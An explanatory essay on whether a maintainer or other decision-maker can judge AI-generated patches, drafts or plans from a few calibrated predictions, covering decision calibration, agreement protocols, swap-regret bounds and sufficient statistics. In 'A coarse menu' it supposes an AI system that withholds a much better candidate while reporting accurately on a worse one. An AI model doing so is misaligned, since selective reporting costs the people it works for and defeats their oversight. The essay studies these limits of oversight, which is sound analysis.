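# Whether generated code, policy drafts and strategies can be summarised by a few decision-relevant quantities

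## What does it mean to summarise a program, a policy draft or a strategy for a decision?

Language models can write a computer program, a draft regulation or a campaign plan within minutes, and a thousand variants within a day. Somebody still has to adopt one or reject them all. Nobody reads a thousand drafts carefully, so that person usually relies on a few predicted quantities, such as the probability that the program passes its tests or a forecast of unemployment under the draft regulation. Researchers in decision theory and machine learning have studied, mostly in other settings, when a short list of numbers is as useful to a decision-maker as the full description, and how much the decision-maker loses when it is not.

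The pressure is clearest in software. Over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) began as an AI agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of annual figures from the code-hosting platform GitHub. As a result, maintainers, who decide whether to accept these changes, have more to read. In a survey described in Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), 64% of maintainers on large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review.

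Take one such maintainer. An AI system has written a patch, a small change meant to repair a reported fault, and the maintainer can accept it, return it for more work or reject it. The maintainer does not read the patch and sees one number: a predicted probability that the tests pass. (Running the tests would settle that point, but test suites can be slow, and sometimes nobody has yet written the tests that count.)

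That one number has to summarise a huge range of possible texts. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write the set of possible responses as the vocabulary raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text 1,000 tokens long, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a good patch with a hundred harmless either-or choices in it (a variable name, the order of two lines) has some 10³⁰ working variants. A probability rounded to a whole percentage takes only 101 values, so at least one value must be shared by more than 10⁴⁶⁹⁶ texts.

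Current predictions of this kind are also fairly weak. *JevCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compared predicted probabilities of passing with official test results on 1,192 patches. The score is the chance that a passing patch gets a higher probability than a failing one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without explanation, scored between 0.56 and 0.60, and a DeepSeek model scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Jev reached 0.99 on the easier question of whether a check that used to fail now passes, because the log already contained the answer.

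### The basic terms

An **output** is what the AI generates and the decision-maker may adopt, which is the patch in this example and could be a policy draft or a strategy in others. The **outcome** is whatever happens afterwards that the decision-maker cares about. For the rest, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard set-up, with a set of actions and a **utility** function U(a, y) that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an action a and an outcome y. Utility in this set-up depends on the output only through the outcome, so a maintainer who dislikes unreadable code must count readability as part of the outcome for it to affect utility.

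The **expected utility** of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the decision is which output x to adopt, V(x) denotes the expected utility of adopting x.

A **summary** is a fixed, short list of quantities f(x), computed or predicted for each output x and used to make the decision. Outputs with the same summary values form a **same-summary set**, even if they differ in other ways. The **residual spread** is the largest difference in expected utility between two outputs in the same set. A summary is **decision-relevant** for a given person if it determines that person's expected utility for each output, exactly or within a stated error.

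*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes a boosted decision tree model that predicted whether an agent would succeed at a coding task. The model scored 0.863 on the same scale where Jev scored below 0.60, and its probabilities matched observed success rates well. So a useful summary can be predicted and checked. But the model's inputs describe the task (the reference repair, the repository and the prompt), so every attempt at the same task gets the same probability. On 17.7% of the tasks, repeated runs gave mixed results. A maintainer who cares about passing tests would find both good and bad patches for each of these tasks, and no refinement of the task features could separate them.

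### Taking a prediction at face value

Suppose for the moment that the maintainer cares only about whether the tests pass, and has these utilities:

| Action | Tests would pass | Tests would fail | Expected utility at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 0 | p |
| Return | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2p |
| Reject | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3p |

The **best response** to a prediction is the action with the highest expected utility, assuming the prediction is correct. With this table, the best response is to reject when p is below 0.2, return when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and accept when it is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, the expected utility is 0.70 for accepting, 0.54 for returning and 0.29 for rejecting.

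Whether it is sensible to take predictions at face value depends on their **calibration**. Predictions are calibrated if, on the occasions when a given value is predicted, outcomes average that value. Roth, in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Likewise, if 70 out of 100 patches marked 0.7 pass, accepting them all earns 0.70 on average. If only 45 pass, accepting them earns 0.45 on average when returning them would have earned 0.49, so the maintainer loses 0.04 per patch by trusting the prediction. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, state that with calibrated predictions, no rule based on the prediction alone does better than best response, which picks the best action taking the prediction at face value.

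This holds only on average, and thirty of the hundred accepted patches fail. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, warn against reading such conditions as guarantees for individual decisions.

A calibrated prediction can still be uninformative, as Noarov and colleagues also point out. Suppose 40% of patches pass. A forecaster who always says 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, and the maintainer returns every patch, for an average of 0.48. Another forecaster sorts the same patches into two equal halves, marked 0.7 and 0.1, and 70% of the first half and 10% of the second do pass. The maintainer now accepts the first half and rejects the second, for an average of 0.585. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second gives a better result because it divides the patches more finely. A predictor with a score close to 0.5 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison would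 hardly divide them at all, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

### One number always exists

In one sense, a short summary trivially exists, because expected utility is a single number. Attaching V(x) to every output leaves no residual spread, whether the output is a patch or a constitution. Numbering all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts and reporting each text's serial number would also leave no residual spread, but it would be useless. Counting quantities therefore settles little by itself. It matters more whether somebody can predict the quantities for a new output, check the predictions against outcomes, and give them to people who want different things.

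Roth observes that the true probability of each outcome, given everything observed, would be enough to choose well under any utility function, but that such probabilities are generally inaccessible. This makes prediction hard. A one-off political event, for example, can't be repeated like a coin toss, so there are no frequencies to compare its probability with. Calibration avoids this problem by pooling different occasions that received the same prediction, so it provides little information about any one of them.

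Expected utility is hard to check because nobody observes it. The maintainer sees what followed one merge, perhaps over several years, and must then judge how good that was. A test result arrives sooner and is much less ambiguous, which explains much of its appeal as a summary, regardless of how well it indicates that the code works.

Whether a summary is decision-relevant also depends on whose decision it is, because people have different aims. Suppose one patch scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for readability, and another scores 0.3 for speed and 0.9 for readability. A maintainer who weighs the two equally assigns both patches an expected utility of 0.6, while a colleague who cares only about readability assigns them 0.3 and 0.9. If the summary is the maintainer's expected utility, the residual spread is zero for the maintainer and at least 0.6 for the colleague. Reporting speed and readability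 separately takes two numbers, but it serves both of them and anyone else who cares about a weighted mixture of the two.

A predicted probability has some of this flexibility, because the forecaster can give the same number without knowing who will use it. Suppose a maintainer of payment software values returning a patch at 0.82 if it would have passed and 0.72 if not. This maintainer accepts a patch only if its predicted probability of passing is above 0.8, and so returns the patch marked 0.7 that the first maintainer accepts.

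### What a good summary guarantees

Suppose a rule g estimates the expected utility V(x) of any output x from its summary f(x), with |g(f(x)) − V(x)| ≤ e for all x. Then the output with the highest estimate has an expected utility at most 2e below that of the best output.

The proof takes one line. Let x* be the output with the highest true expected utility and x′ the one with the highest reading. Then

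V(x*) ≤ g(f(x*)) + e ≤ g(f(x′)) + e ≤ V(x′) + 2e.

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest reading. The factor of 2 is needed because, with e = 0.1, a patch worth 0.8 and a patch worth 0.6 can both have a reading of 0.7, and choosing the worse one loses 0.2, which is 2e. The same argument applies to accepting, returning or rejecting a single patch, provided the error bound holds for each action.

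If the residual spread is s, assigning each same-summary set the midpoint of its range gives e = s/2, so the loss is at most s. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a similar result for an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. They grouped situations in which the value of every action differs by at most ε, and showed that an agent planning with the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. For a one-off choice, γ is 0 and the bound is 2ε. This is twice the bound above because they let a group's value be any weighted average of its members, which can be off by as much as ε, while the midpoint is off by at most ε/2. They allow a tolerance because in many environments no two situations are identical, so exact grouping is often useless.

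The guarantee depends on the words "for every output", because accuracy on average over past outputs gives no such bound. Suppose a score is exactly right for 9,999 patches in 10,000, all worth 0.7, but gives 0.99 to the remaining one, which is worth nothing. The average error is about 0.0001, and a spot check of 1,000 patches would miss the flaw nine times in ten. A maintainer who takes the top-scoring patch out of ten will nearly always get one worth 0.7. Out of 10,000, the top scorer is worthless 63% of the time, and the expected utility of the choice falls to about 0.26. Out of 50,000, it is below 0.01. Expected utility falls as the search grows because a larger search is more likely to include an overrated patch, which then gets the top score.

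Huang and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a learned scorer picks one. They measure the scorer's mean squared error ε² over the responses the model ordinarily produces. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/N and another that grows as √(N·ε²), and they construct cases in which the loss grows at about that rate. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell.

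Average accuracy can still usefully limit the loss if the selection is cautious. Huang and colleagues also give a more cautious selection rule, whose loss is of order √(C·ε²) and does not get worse as N grows. C is large when the model rarely writes the kind of response one hopes to match. To match a typical response from the best hundredth of what the model writes, C is 100, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows a loss of order 0.1, which is ten times that error but still a usable bound.

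### Three things that might be small

"A few quantities" can describe the available choices, the outcomes, or the outputs themselves. It is easy to show that one of these is small, but that is not enough to show that the whole problem is small.

The maintainer chooses among three actions, however many patches exist. This makes the predictions much easier to check, because decision calibration requires only that they be right on average over the cases that lead to each action. But if the maintainer asks for 10,000 candidate patches and wants the best, choosing each candidate is a separate action, and a check on the original three is no longer enough.

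Outcomes may have a short description even when outputs do not. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) note in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* that if the outcome is yes or no, one probability describes its whole distribution. The full distribution of a continuous quantity, such as a price or next year's rainfall, may have no finite description, so they look for a small set of expected values that suffices for a given family of aims.

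A summary of a program, policy draft or strategy would replace its text with some of its features. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, do this for recommender systems, where a film's genre or director can stand in for the film. The replacement is exact if the film has no direct effect, meaning that it influences the result only through the recorded features. They add that this condition is difficult to verify in practice.

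A single case can be simple in one respect and complex in another. A patch either passes its tests or fails, and there are only three options to choose from, yet changing "<" to "<=" can turn a pass into a fail without changing the patch's length, style or list of files touched. In a draft tax law, two or three rates and thresholds may determine nearly all of the outcome, but that outcome is spread over millions of households and many years. A chess strategy ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so two probabilities describe the outcome completely, but a player choosing among strategies has as many options as there are strategies.

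## Why does the number of possible outputs matter for calibration guarantees?

Calibration guarantees exist for a maintainer choosing among three actions and for one choosing among 10,000 candidate patches. The known guarantees need far more data in the second case, and some of that data may be impossible to collect.

### Calibration for decisions

Full calibration is hard to achieve when the outcome can take many values. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for C different results of running a patch, such as passing, crashing or failing one particular test. Full calibration requires that, across all the occasions when the forecaster gives the same list of C probabilities, each result occurs as often as predicted. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with C. Zhao and colleagues introduced **decision calibration** to avoid this problem. It requires the average utility a decision-maker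 would expect from the predicted probabilities to match the average actually obtained, for every utility function in a chosen family and every best-response rule from that family.

Noarov and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, which also lets the decision-maker estimate what other actions would have earned. It groups occasions by the action that is the best response to the prediction, and requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome within each group.

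For example, suppose a forecaster gives 100 patches a 0.6 chance of passing and another 100 a 0.9 chance, and 75% of each group pass. These predictions are not calibrated. But a maintainer with the utilities in the earlier table accepts anything above 0.5, and so accepts all 200 patches. Their average prediction and pass rate are both 0.75, so this maintainer gets the average utility they expected. The maintainer of payment software accepts only patches above 0.8, which are the ones marked 0.9. This maintainer expects an average utility of 0.90 but gets 0.75, and returning those patches would have given 0.795. The same predictions are therefore decision-calibrated for the first maintainer but not for the second.

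The grouped condition rules out **swap regret**, which is the average amount a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other one, such as returning every patch they accepted. Suppose utility is linear in the outcome, so that an action's average utility equals its utility at the average outcome. Let p̄ and ȳ be the average prediction and average outcome over the occasions when the maintainer accepted. Then

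U(return, ȳ) = U(return, p̄) ≤ U(accept, p̄) = U(accept, ȳ).

The two equalities come from decision calibration, and the inequality holds because accepting was the best response to every prediction in the group. So returning all these patches would have earned no more than accepting them.

For decision calibration, the number of averages to check depends on the number of actions instead of the number of possible predictions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a sample whose size is polynomial in the number of actions, the number of outcome classes and 1/ε is enough to test whether a predictor is decision calibrated within an error ε, and to repair it if it isn't. Their repair procedure finds the grouping with the largest bias, shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. On images of skin lesions, with seven diagnoses and three actions, it converged in about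 five steps and narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration for all utility functions is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Noarov and colleagues keep the computation manageable by using a limited list of utility functions.

The number of actions also limits how large a summary has to be. For a fixed utility function with K actions, Zhao and colleagues turn a decision-calibrated predictor into a fully calibrated one that gives at most K different forecasts and leads to the same decisions. A maintainer choosing among three actions therefore needs at most three different forecasts.

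### Agreement by exchanging recommendations

An AI system and a maintainer often know different things about a patch. Collina and colleagues designed a protocol in which two such parties exchange only recommended actions:

1. A new case arrives each day, and each party sees its own information about it.
2. The AI system predicts the outcome and sends the action that is the best response to its prediction.
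3. The maintainer makes a prediction, which can take the AI's recommendation into account, and replies with the best response to that.
4. They stop if each party, going by its own prediction, rates the other's action within ε of the best one. Otherwise they continue to take turns, revising their predictions as they go.
5. After the conversation, both see the outcome and can use it to improve later predictions.

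Both parties evaluate actions with the maintainer's utility function, so the protocol does not cover an AI system with different aims.

The parties must satisfy **conversation decision calibration**. For every round and every pair of actions *a* and *a′*, the speaker's average prediction must equal the average outcome over the days on which the speaker recommends *a* right after the other party recommended *a′*. For instance, if the maintainer often answers "accept" with "reject", the maintainer's predicted pass rate on those days must match the actual pass rate.

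If both parties satisfy this condition closely enough, they agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, they agree within about 100 rounds on nine days out of ten. To see why, note that a speaker overrules the previous recommendation only when they expect to gain more than ε, and calibration ensures that such expectations are right on average. As long as at least a fraction δ of days remain in dispute, each round therefore raises average utility by at least about εδ. Utility cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most about 1/(εδ) such rounds.

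The bound on rounds does not depend on d, the number of entries in the outcome vector. If the parties exchanged full numerical predictions instead, the bound would be d/(ε²δ), or 1,000 rounds per entry with the same ε and δ.

Two parties can agree without having combined what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits, which carries over to patches. Suppose a patch writes dates in one of two formats, and works only if the server reads the same format. The AI system knows which format the patch writes, and the maintainer knows which one the server reads. If the patch and the server are each equally likely to use either format, both parties give the patch a 50% chance of working, and they agree immediately. With the utilities in the table, accepting and returning are tied at 0.50. If the parties had shared their information,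 they would have accepted the working patches and rejected the others, for an average of 0.75.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Each round has one condition for each pair of actions, so |A| actions give |A|² conditions. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, the number of days that suffices is proportional to |A|⁵ and to d³/(ε²δ²).

| Choice | Actions | Conditions per round | Factor \|A\|⁵ in the bound |
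|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, return or reject | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Ten finalists, or none | 11 | 121 | 161,051 |
| 10,000 candidate patches | 10,000 | 100 million | 10²⁰ |

This upper bound is probably loose. The bias of Noarov and colleagues' algorithm on any group of days grows only as the square root of the number of days in the group, up to logarithmic factors. If each pair of actions has a bias of that size, the error term in the agreement theorem shrinks as |A|/√T after T days, so the number of cases needed grows as |A|². With ε = δ = 0.1 and ignoring other factors, three actions need about 90,000 cases and 10,000 actions need about 10¹². This estimate assumes that recommendations are spread evenly over all pairs. If nearly all of them fall on a few actions, the number of cases needed is closer to the number for those few.

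Pooling days also assumes that an action means the same thing every time. That is roughly true of "accept", but "adopt candidate 17" refers to a different text each day, so an average over the days on which someone recommended it would mix unrelated patches. The actions would need labels that keep their meaning from day to day, such as a candidate's rank or some of its features.

### An outcome for every patch

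The agreement theorem also assumes that there is a single outcome vector, that it stays the same whichever action the parties choose, and that utility is linear in it. Weather fits this well, since taking an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. Whether a given patch would pass its tests also fits, because the answer is the same whether the maintainer accepts or rejects the patch.

When the choice is among 10,000 patches, the relevant outcome is how each patch would perform if adopted. One can write this as a vector y with 10,000 entries, where the utility of adopting patch a is the entry y_a. Utility is then linear in y, so the theorem formally applies. But d now equals |A|, so the stated bound grows as |A|⁸, which is 10³² for 10,000 patches. Some of this growth is an artefact of the proof, which adds up errors over all d entries even though each action's utility depends on only one.

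A harder problem is that both parties must see the whole vector when the day ends. If the outcome is a test result and the tests are quick to run, someone can run them on all 10,000 patches. If the outcome is how much trouble a patch causes over a year of use, the maintainer observes it only for the patch they merged. Likewise, a government that enacts one draft of a law never observes what unemployment would have been under the other 9,999.

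Calibration loses much of its value if we record only what happened next, because the action can change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 30% chance that the software will crash next month, and a cautious maintainer always responds by rejecting the patch. The old fault remains and the software crashes in 30% of such months, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Accepting the patch would have cut the risk to 5%, but the record can't show this because the maintainer never accepted it.

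Noarov and colleagues mention that outcomes in games may depend on the players' actions. Kim and Perdomo (2023) study prediction in settings where decisions influence outcomes. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) cites them among work on omniprediction, which attempts to train one predictor to serve many decision-makers.

### Lower bounds for large action sets

A better algorithm could reduce these requirements only up to a limit. Decision calibration rules out swap regret, so achieving it takes at least as much data as achieving low swap regret, and there are lower bounds on how much data that takes.

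Suppose a decision-maker chooses one of N actions in each round and then learns what every action would have earned. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that reaching an average swap regret of ε takes about N/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about a million rounds. Doing nearly as well as the best single action takes only about (log N)/ε² rounds, roughly 900 here, but that is a weak standard when the actions are code patches and the best patch differs from case to case.

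Dagan and colleagues found an algorithm that mostly avoids the factor N, provided the decision-maker can choose a probability distribution over actions and is judged on its expected payoff. It needs about (log N/ε²)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring constants. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10²⁹ rounds, compared with a million when the factor N is present. The algorithm needs fewer rounds only when N is enormous. If the actions are all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, it needs about 10⁶⁰ rounds instead of 10⁴⁷⁰¹, though neither is feasible.

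They also prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. The number of rounds must grow either almost in proportion to N/ε² or exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Hu and Wu credit Peng and Rubinstein, and Dagan and colleagues, with lower bounds that are polynomial in the number of actions. These results describe rates of growth and do not give usable minimums. For example, with N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula in Dagan and colleagues' theorem gives less than one round.

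The guarantee requires more rounds when the learner sees only the payoff of the chosen action, as with the maintainer who learns only how the merged patch behaves. The known lower bound is then of order N log N/ε², which is about nine million rounds for 10,000 actions and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants.

Actions with a shared structure can be easier to handle. Noarov and colleagues consider choices such as a route through a road network. The number of routes is exponential in the number of roads, but a route's travel time is the sum of the times for its roads, so it is enough to predict a time for each road. Their guarantee compares the decision-maker with the best fixed route, both overall and on chosen subsets of days (rainy days with a toll road, for example). This is weaker than a full swap-regret guarantee.

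A patch made up of 100 optional edits has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and 100 separate values often can't summarise them because the effects of the edits don't add up. If one edit renames a function and another updates the code that calls it, the program works with both edits or neither, and breaks with just one. Adding a separate value for each edit can't reproduce this pattern.

Even when payoffs add up, average swap regret can fall very slowly. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker who picks up to m elements out of d and sees only the total payoff. Its algorithm is the first whose swap regret in this setting depends only polylogarithmically on the number of combinations. After T rounds, its average swap regret is of order log(d log T)/log T. With 100 elements, and ignoring the constant,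 reducing this to 0.1 takes about 10⁴⁰ rounds.

Much of this slowness is inherent in the problem. Kontogiannis and colleagues use a lower bound by Daskalakis and colleagues to show that in some problems average swap regret must stay above order 1/(log T)⁶ until T is exponential in a power of d. This bound falls more slowly than any fixed power of 1/T.

### When many actions cost nothing extra

Suppose a town has 10,000 draft plans for flood defence and knows how well each would do with and without a flood. The only unknown is whether the river will flood, so the probability of a flood is enough to compare all 10,000 plans.

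For yes-or-no outcomes like this one, Hu and Wu prove that their forecasting algorithm achieves an average swap regret of order log T/√T simultaneously for every decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions each has. An earlier bound by Roth and Shi grew in proportion to the number of actions.

The proof breaks any decision about a yes-or-no outcome into a weighted mixture of simple ones, each with a single threshold where the best action changes. In a simple decision, a biased prediction does harm only if the bias moves it across the threshold. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 different probabilities, 100 times each, and every one is off by 0.1, so the average calibration error is 0.1. If the threshold is 0.5 and a correct choice is worth 1, only predictions within 0.1 of the threshold can lead to the wrong action. These are about a fifth of the total, and each causes a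 loss of at most 0.2, so the average loss is at most about 0.04. Adding more actions adds more thresholds, but each gets a smaller weight in the mixture.

Hu and Wu also explain why this does not contradict the lower bounds. A payoff table with a row for each plan and a column for each of two states of the world has rank at most 2, meaning that every row is a combination of at most two basic rows. The payoffs of the 10,000 plans therefore can't vary independently from day to day. General lower bounds for swap regret allow payoffs to vary much more freely.

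Whether generated patches are like flood plans depends on why they succeed or fail. If any patch can pass or fail independently of the others, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, the table has rank 10,000, and we still need 10,000 probabilities. If each patch's success depends on one of five unknown facts about the server, the table has rank at most 6. Five probabilities then give the chance of success for all 10,000 patches, provided we know which fact each patch depends on.

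Hu and Wu's theorem covers only a single yes-or-no outcome, however, and the number of rounds needed for full calibration grows quickly with the number of dimensions d. The classical method needs about (1/ε)^d rounds, ignoring constants in the exponent. With ε = 0.1, that is 10⁵ rounds for five dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that needs roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds when the forecasts are probabilities over d outcomes. For 10,000 outcomes this is about 10⁴⁰⁰, which is far fewer but still impractical. The paper also proves that, for large enough d, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. So a simple underlying state makes a large set of actions manageable, but the state has to be very simple unless the forecaster gives up full calibration and aims at particular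 decisions.

### A coarse menu

The obvious solution is to let the AI system pick one of the 10,000 patches and ask the maintainer only whether to accept, return or reject it. This reduces the number of conditions per round from 100 million to nine and, by the more favourable estimate above, reduces the data needed by a factor of about 11 million. "Accept" has a stable meaning, and only the proposed patch has to be tested.

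Calibrating on proposed patches also gives some protection against overrated ones. The earlier score rates ordinary patches correctly at 0.7 but gives 0.99 to one worthless patch in every 10,000, so trusting the top scorer out of 10,000 earned about 0.26 on average. A forecaster who recalibrates on past proposals would learn that a score of 0.99 means a worthless patch. A maintainer who treats the recalibrated scores as chances of passing would then reject those patches, accept the ones marked 0.7, and get about 0.57 on average. That is much better than 0.26, but still less than the 0.70 available every time from an ordinary patch.

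The maintainer can't recover that difference because the menu has no action such as "propose a different patch". Suppose an AI system always proposes a patch with a 55% chance of passing and accurately reports that chance, without mentioning another patch with a 95% chance. The maintainer earns 0.55 on average by accepting, compared with 0.51 by returning the patch and about 0.34 by rejecting it, and so has no swap regret over the menu. The predictions are calibrated, and the two parties agree in the first exchange. The maintainer still loses 0.40 per patch compared with the best candidate, whether the AI system searched badly or had some other reason to prefer its proposal. The AI system can also choose any patch with the same chance of passing, which matters if the maintainer cares about anything besides the tests.

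A slightly longer list of options helps a little. With ten finalists and the option of taking none, there are 121 conditions per round. The maintainer can compare real alternatives, but the AI system still chooses all ten finalists.

Testing the rejected candidates at random addresses the problem more directly, at least where tests are easy to run. If 1% of the candidates are better than the proposed patch, 300 random tests will find a better one about 95% of the time. If only one of 10,000 candidates is better, a 95% chance of finding it takes 9,500 tests.

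## When do a few predicted statistics of the outcome suffice?

One probability was enough to compare 10,000 flood-defence plans because the only unknown was whether the river would flood. But many outcomes are quantities, such as next year's unemployment rate or the hours of work a patch saves. A quantity's distribution can have infinitely many shapes, so a forecaster has to choose which statistics to report. The right choice depends on who will use the forecast and for what.

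### A retailer with a changing wholesale price

Gopalan and colleagues use the example of a retailer who must decide how much of an item to stock in each store before knowing the demand. The order t and the demand y both lie between 0 and 1. The item sells for 1 per unit and costs c per unit wholesale, so the retailer's loss is

ct − min(t, y),

which is the cost of the order minus the revenue from whatever sells.

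Each extra unit a retailer orders costs the wholesale price, c, and brings in 1 if demand exceeds the order. The retailer should therefore increase the order until the chance that demand exceeds it falls to c. The best order is then the (1 − c) quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability 1 − c. If c is 0.4, the retailer orders the 60% quantile and needs to know nothing else about demand.

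But the wholesale price fluctuates, and the forecaster may have to build the model before anyone knows the price. Suppose demand in one store is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and demand in another is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Both medians are 0.5, so at a price of 0.5 the retailer orders 0.5 for each store. At a price of 0.1, the best orders are 0.9 and 0.58, but a retailer who had only the medians couldn't tell the stores apart. A retailer who might face any price needs every quantile, which means the whole distribution.

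The median also isn't enough to choose between the stores. At a price of 0.5, the retailer orders the same amount for both, but expects a profit of 0.125 in the first store and 0.225 in the second, because the first is more often left with a lot of unsold stock.

### Sufficient statistics

A **statistic**, as Gopalan and colleagues use the word, is the expected value of a bounded function of the outcome y, such as the mean of y or the probability that y exceeds 0.3. A set of statistics is **sufficient** for a family of losses if their values determine a near-optimal action for every loss in the family, whatever the distribution of y.

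To find such sets, they look for functions s₁, …, s_d that can approximate every loss in the family. For every loss ℓ and action t, there must be weights r₀, …, r_d such that, for every outcome y,

|r₀ + r₁s₁(y) + … + r_d s_d(y) − ℓ(y, t)| ≤ ε.

The same weights then turn the d predicted statistics into an estimate of the expected loss of t, with an error of at most ε. The action with the lowest estimate has an expected loss within 2ε of the best action's, by the same argument as for a summary with error e. The smallest d that works is the **approximate dimension** of the family. The forecaster predicts the d statistics without knowing which loss matters, and each user supplies the weights.

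For a yes-or-no outcome, this takes one statistic and involves no error, because any loss can be written as

ℓ(y, t) = ℓ(0, t) + y·(ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t)).

The retailer's quantile is not a statistic in this sense, because it isn't an expected value. Even if the wholesale price is fixed, the approximation takes many statistics, since it has to cover the loss from every possible order. But they let the retailer estimate how much each order would earn, which would have revealed the difference between the two stores.

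### How many statistics a family needs

The table gives the number of statistics for several families when the outcome lies between 0 and 1. The last two rows omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Family of losses | Sufficient statistics | Number at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss, yes-or-no outcome | The probability of "yes" | 1 |
| Squared error, (y − t)² | Means of y and y² | 2 |
| Even powers up to p, such as (y − t)⁴ | Means of y, y², …, yᵖ | p |
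| Convex and Lipschitz in y | About ε^(−2/3) | 22 |
| Lipschitz in y | About 1/ε | 100 |

A loss is Lipschitz here if changing the outcome by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. For such a loss, the forecaster can divide the range into 100 intervals of width 0.01 and predict the probability of each. Treating every outcome as if it were at the lower end of its interval changes the loss by at most 0.01. A better choice of statistics can't greatly reduce the number needed, because Gopalan and colleagues prove that an error of ε requires at least 1/(4ε) statistics, or 25 in this case.

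Convex losses, whose graphs never bend downwards, need fewer statistics. On a grid of 100 points, any convex function is a straight line plus a weighted sum of hinges, functions that stay at zero up to some point and then rise with slope 1. The construction keeps only about 22 evenly spaced hinges. It rebuilds each missing hinge by adding a few step functions to the nearest kept hinge, and a fairly small set of other functions can approximate all the steps.

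However, the figure of 22 reflects only a growth rate and isn't a usable count. The proved upper bound also includes a factor of log³(1/ε), which is about 98 at ε = 0.01, so the 100 intervals are still the better option unless ε is much smaller. The rate can't be improved, because Gopalan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order ε^(−2/3). This lower bound applies even to the absolute error |y − t|, although the median alone determines the best action for that loss.

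For even powers, multiplying out (y − t)ᵖ gives a sum of powers of y, so the first p moments (the means of y, y² and so on) suffice exactly. If a small error ε is acceptable, about √(p·log(1/ε)) moments are enough. For powers up to 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 21 moments instead of 100, ignoring constants.

*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) notes that for some families of utilities, no finite list of statistics suffices. Suppose each user gets utility 1 if the outcome reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many of these utilities, and any two differ by 1 at some outcome. But combinations of d fixed functions can include only finitely many bounded functions that are all well apart from each other, so no finite d is enough to approximate every one of these utilities with an error below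 1/2.

A larger family also makes calibration harder. According to *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026), controlling the errors for every bounded way of responding to a forecast requires full calibration in general.

Full calibration takes a lot of computation even for a modest number of statistics, and the running time of Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm is exponential in the number of statistics. If the forecaster rounds each statistic to one of 100 values, two statistics have 10,000 combinations to check, 22 have 10⁴⁴ and 100 have 10²⁰⁰. So nobody could fully calibrate a summary of 22 numbers, even though a person could easily read one.

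Predicting several statistics separately can produce impossible combinations. If a forecaster predicts a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.2, no distribution has both, since the mean square can't be less than the square of the mean, which is 0.25. Calibration mostly prevents this, because the averages of real outcomes always fit some distribution.

### How many numbers must a forecaster report?

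Another way of counting allows reports other than expected values, such as the median and the retailer's quantile. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) starts from loss functions that score a forecaster's report against the actual outcome. A loss function **elicits** a property of the distribution if reporting the property's true value gives the lowest expected loss. For example, squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median. Machine learning models usually learn by minimising a loss on past outcomes, so the choice of loss determines which property they learn.

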